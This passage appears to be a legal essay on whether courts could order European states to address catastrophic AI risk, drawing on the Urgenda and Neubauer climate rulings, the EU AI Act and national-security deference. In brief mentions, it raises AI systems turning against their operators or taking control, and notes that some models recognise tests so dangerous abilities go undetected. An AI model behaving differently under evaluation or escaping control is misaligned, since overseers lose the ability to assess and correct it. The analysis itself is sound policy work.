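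The government would answer that the same report found that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks. But the report used evidence from before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the argument that AI systems fail at long tasks has clearly become weaker. The claimants would still have to show that a capable system might turn against its operators.

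They would therefore do well to put the engineered pandemic first and loss of control second.

### The missing number

Nobody has produced an AI equivalent of the 25% emissions cut in *Urgenda*. Bengio and colleagues think it is hard even to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before a government should require safeguards.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A court could not use this threshold like a carbon budget, because it only determines which developers have extra duties and does not mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Developers can also build equally capable models with fewer calculations as training methods improve.

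The claimants would have to ask for particular duties instead:

| Duty | What judges could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test the most capable models | Whether qualified evaluators examine them and the government considers the results | Some models recognise tests, so dangerous abilities may go undetected |
| License them | Whether developers need permission above a set level of capability | Governments have not agreed on the level |
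| Make developers report | Whether an authority hears about serious incidents | It learns only what developers notice and disclose |
| Prepare for an emergency | Whether the state has a plan and has practised it | A plan limits the damage but leaves the cause |

Preparation is the easiest of these for a court to order, because a state can do it without anyone else's cooperation. Licensing is the hardest. Even in California, home to several leading developers, the governor vetoed a milder bill in 2024 that would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it.

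Judges could use the European Court's "common ground" method to turn any of these duties into a legal minimum. The Hoge Raad quoted a European ruling that a state need not have ratified the treaties from which judges draw this common ground, and that it is enough for the treaties to show a continuous development in the law. For AI, the sources would include the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which both rely on assessing and reducing risks. The United Nations panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument but finds them fragmented and mostly at company level, and they seldom measure whether anything has become safer.

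There is some agreement that someone should assess the risks of AI, but almost none on how safe it must be. A court could probably find that a state where nobody assesses these risks has fallen below the minimum standard, but it would struggle to justify a stricter requirement.

### Results or procedures?

A duty of result would require the state to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below, say, one in a million a year. Nobody can measure that risk, so judges could not tell whether the government had obeyed. A duty of procedure is much easier to check. For example, the court could order the government to do the following every year:

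- publish an assessment of catastrophic AI risk to its residents
- respond to the main findings of the international scientific reports
- state what it will do about each serious danger, or give its reasons for doing nothing

A judge can check all of this without understanding how a language model works. This kind of review also has good legal authority. The Hoge Raad cited a European Court of Human Rights judgment against Georgia over air pollution from a power plant near people's homes. The European Court said it was not its task to decide exactly what Georgia should have done, but that a state must use "detailed and rigorous data" to justify making some people bear a heavy burden for everyone else. Georgia had submitted no relevant environmental studies.

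German judges might be more reluctant. In *Neubauer* they declined to impose a separate duty on parliament to investigate the facts or give reasons. But in the collider case they expected the government to obtain an expert analysis, so claimants in Germany should probably direct this request at the government.

The state may reply that it lacks the expertise, and the United Nations panel confirms that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models. That would excuse a small country from testing every model itself, but would hardly excuse it from hiring a few specialists and reading what foreign institutes publish.

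The obvious weakness is that a government can publish a thorough assessment and change nothing. The duty to give reasons helps a little, because if a government describes a danger in detail and then ignores it, the next claimant can use that description as evidence.

### A country with no leading developer

The Dutch and German courts both held that a small share of the world's emissions does not excuse a state. AI development is even more concentrated among countries than emissions are. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

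The courts' argument that no reduction in emissions is negligible works because emissions add up. It doesn't apply to AI risk, which does not add up in this way. If five developers could each cause a disaster, stopping one still leaves four, and a single careless developer may be enough to cause one.

The principle that each state answers for its own conduct does apply to AI. It could cover data centres on the state's territory, the AI systems its authorities buy, companies that sell synthetic DNA, and exports. Exports could matter a lot for the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands therefore plays a much larger part in AI development than one would expect from the number of Dutch AI companies.

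A government could also argue that the EU is responsible for the matter. The Dutch state argued this unsuccessfully in *Urgenda*, pointing to the EU's emissions trading system. The argument is stronger for AI, because only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A national court would have to limit its order to what the state still controls, such as emergency planning, public purchases and its own vote in the EU.

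### What residents would lose

In the climate cases, governments mostly weighed emission cuts against economic costs. AI also has benefits for life and health. The United Nations panel reports that radiologists have used it to detect breast cancer earlier, and that over 3 million researchers use the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind. If a court order kept such tools from patients, the right to life would be a reason against the order as well as for it.

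The European Convention does not require a state to bear a disproportionate burden, so a government would have a strong defence against a claim for a broad ban. It would have a weak defence against a claim for risk assessments and emergency plans, which take nothing away from patients. The claimants could also argue that safety and benefits do not always conflict. The United Nations (2026) quoted Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, as warning that on the current path "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises".

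### The same claim in Germany

If the residents sued in Germany and the judges followed *Neubauer*, the steps would look different:

| Step in the German reasoning | The hypothetical AI claim |
|---|---|
| The complainants are personally affected, even if everyone else is too | Likely met, if they can explain how the harm would happen |
| The state has breached its duty to protect life | Doubtful |
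| Today's law uses up people's later freedom | Missing, except perhaps for open-weight models |
| Article 20a covers the danger | Doubtful |
| The court can set a deadline for better rules | Likely met |

German case law on the duty to protect life could help either side. In the collider case, the judges said that current science must "practically exclude" apocalyptic consequences. When the UN panel's report came out, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is almost exactly the situation that standard forbids. But the court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing or far too little, and Germany could cite the AI Act to show that it has acted.

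Uncertainty would help the state too. In *Neubauer*, the Federal Constitutional Court cited the wide ranges in the IPCC's estimates as a reason to leave parliament more discretion, and estimates of AI risk are far less precise. But the judges repeatedly limited their findings to what they could see "presently", so complainants who lost an AI case could bring another with better evidence.

#### What could take the place of the carbon budget?

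The freedom argument works only if current law lets people use up something that nobody can restore. In the climate case, that was the carbon budget.

The closest match in AI is the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. If the law lets a company publish a model that helps people create dangerous viruses, a later government might have to monitor laboratories, DNA orders and powerful computers much more closely, restricting everyone's freedom.

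Even this comparison is imperfect. There is no fixed number of safe releases, and one model might do more damage than a thousand others. Better vaccines could also make the later restrictions unnecessary. The German climate law itself allotted the emissions, whereas a company needs no German permission to publish a model.

Growing dependence on AI is a weaker candidate for irreversible harm. If hospitals and power grids come to rely on AI systems, switching those systems off will be disruptive but still possible.

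The freedom argument also fits the worst disasters badly, because if AI had killed everyone or taken control, no state would be left to impose later restrictions.

#### Does Article 20a cover AI?

Article 20a protects "the natural foundations of life". It could apply to the electricity that data centres use, but that would be another climate claim. It might apply to an AI system that destroyed ecosystems, but the wording would be hard to apply to a virus that killed people and left forests and rivers intact.

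The claimants could argue from the article's purpose. The court said in 2021 that the article exists partly because future generations have no voice in politics, and they equally have no voice in decisions about AI. But the drafters wrote a clause about nature, and judges would need courage to extend it to technology in general.

The right to life is a better basis for protecting future generations, because the court also derived the state's objective duty towards them from that right. But living complainants would first have to show, as in *Neubauer*, that a law affects their own freedom, and showing this is the hardest step in the AI case.

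### National security and rival states

Courts usually defer to governments on defence. In 1987 the German Constitutional Court applied much the same lenient test under which the health claim in *Neubauer* later failed, and rejected complaints from people who lived near US chemical weapons depots. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a lower court should not have decided for itself that exports of F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel had to stop. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the export licence.

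A government could add an argument specific to AI, that a court order meant to save lives could instead cause deaths. Armies and security services increasingly need the best models, and the ability that helps an attacker find a software flaw also helps a defender repair it. The United Nations panel describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. If one country obeys its judges and holds back while its rivals don't, its residents lose this protection, and the most powerful systems may end up with the least careful governments. The judges would also have issued the order without seeing the secret intelligence that ministers see.

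Slowing one AI developer may give another more influence. This is a very good argument against an order to halt or limit AI development, and the climate rulings do not answer it. A Dutch emissions cut does not make a Chinese coal plant more dangerous, and in *Urgenda* the state offered no evidence that companies would move abroad. In an AI case, the state might have plenty of evidence of competition.

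The security objection is much weaker against a duty to assess risks and prepare. A plan for responding to an engineered pandemic is useful whether the virus comes from a hostile state, a criminal or an accident, and the government can keep the sensitive parts secret. The objection is also weaker in countries with no leading AI developer, because they have no lead to protect. It is therefore strongest in the United States and China, where a successful claim would also do the most good.

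### Could a court hold the next government to today's AI rules?

The claimants might fear that the next government will drop the current one's reasonable AI rules. How much a court could do about that depends on the kind of rule.

Executive orders offer a claimant almost nothing, because an American president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, and such orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court. President Biden issued an order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The order required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, so Druzin and colleagues understate its scope when they write that it dealt only with problems such as fraud, disinformation and cybersecurity.

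Voluntary commitments are weaker still. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties, so a judge could not hold the companies or a later president to it. But claimants could use it as evidence. If the leading developers have agreed to outside safety checks, a European government will find it harder to argue that requiring such checks is an unreasonable burden.

The EU's AI Act is much harder for a single government to escape. No national parliament can repeal it, and if a country ignores its duties under the Act, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. But the EU can amend the Act by ordinary legislation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on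 27 July 2026, six days before many of these duties were to apply.

The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant to a catastrophe. They require developers to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But these duties fall on companies, so residents could not use them to make their own government do much. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for defence or national security.

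The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so a country that has ratified it remains bound after an election, though a government can withdraw with a few months' notice. The convention has no court of its own and excludes national defence, and its drafters deliberately wrote its principles "at a high level of generality". A judge would find little in it to enforce directly.

The AI treaty could matter more indirectly. If judges used it as common ground when they interpreted the right to life, the resulting duty would rest on the European Convention on Human Rights, so a government could leave the AI treaty and still have the duty. But if many countries left the treaty, or the EU kept postponing its AI rules, a later court would have less reason to think that European states agree on any minimum.
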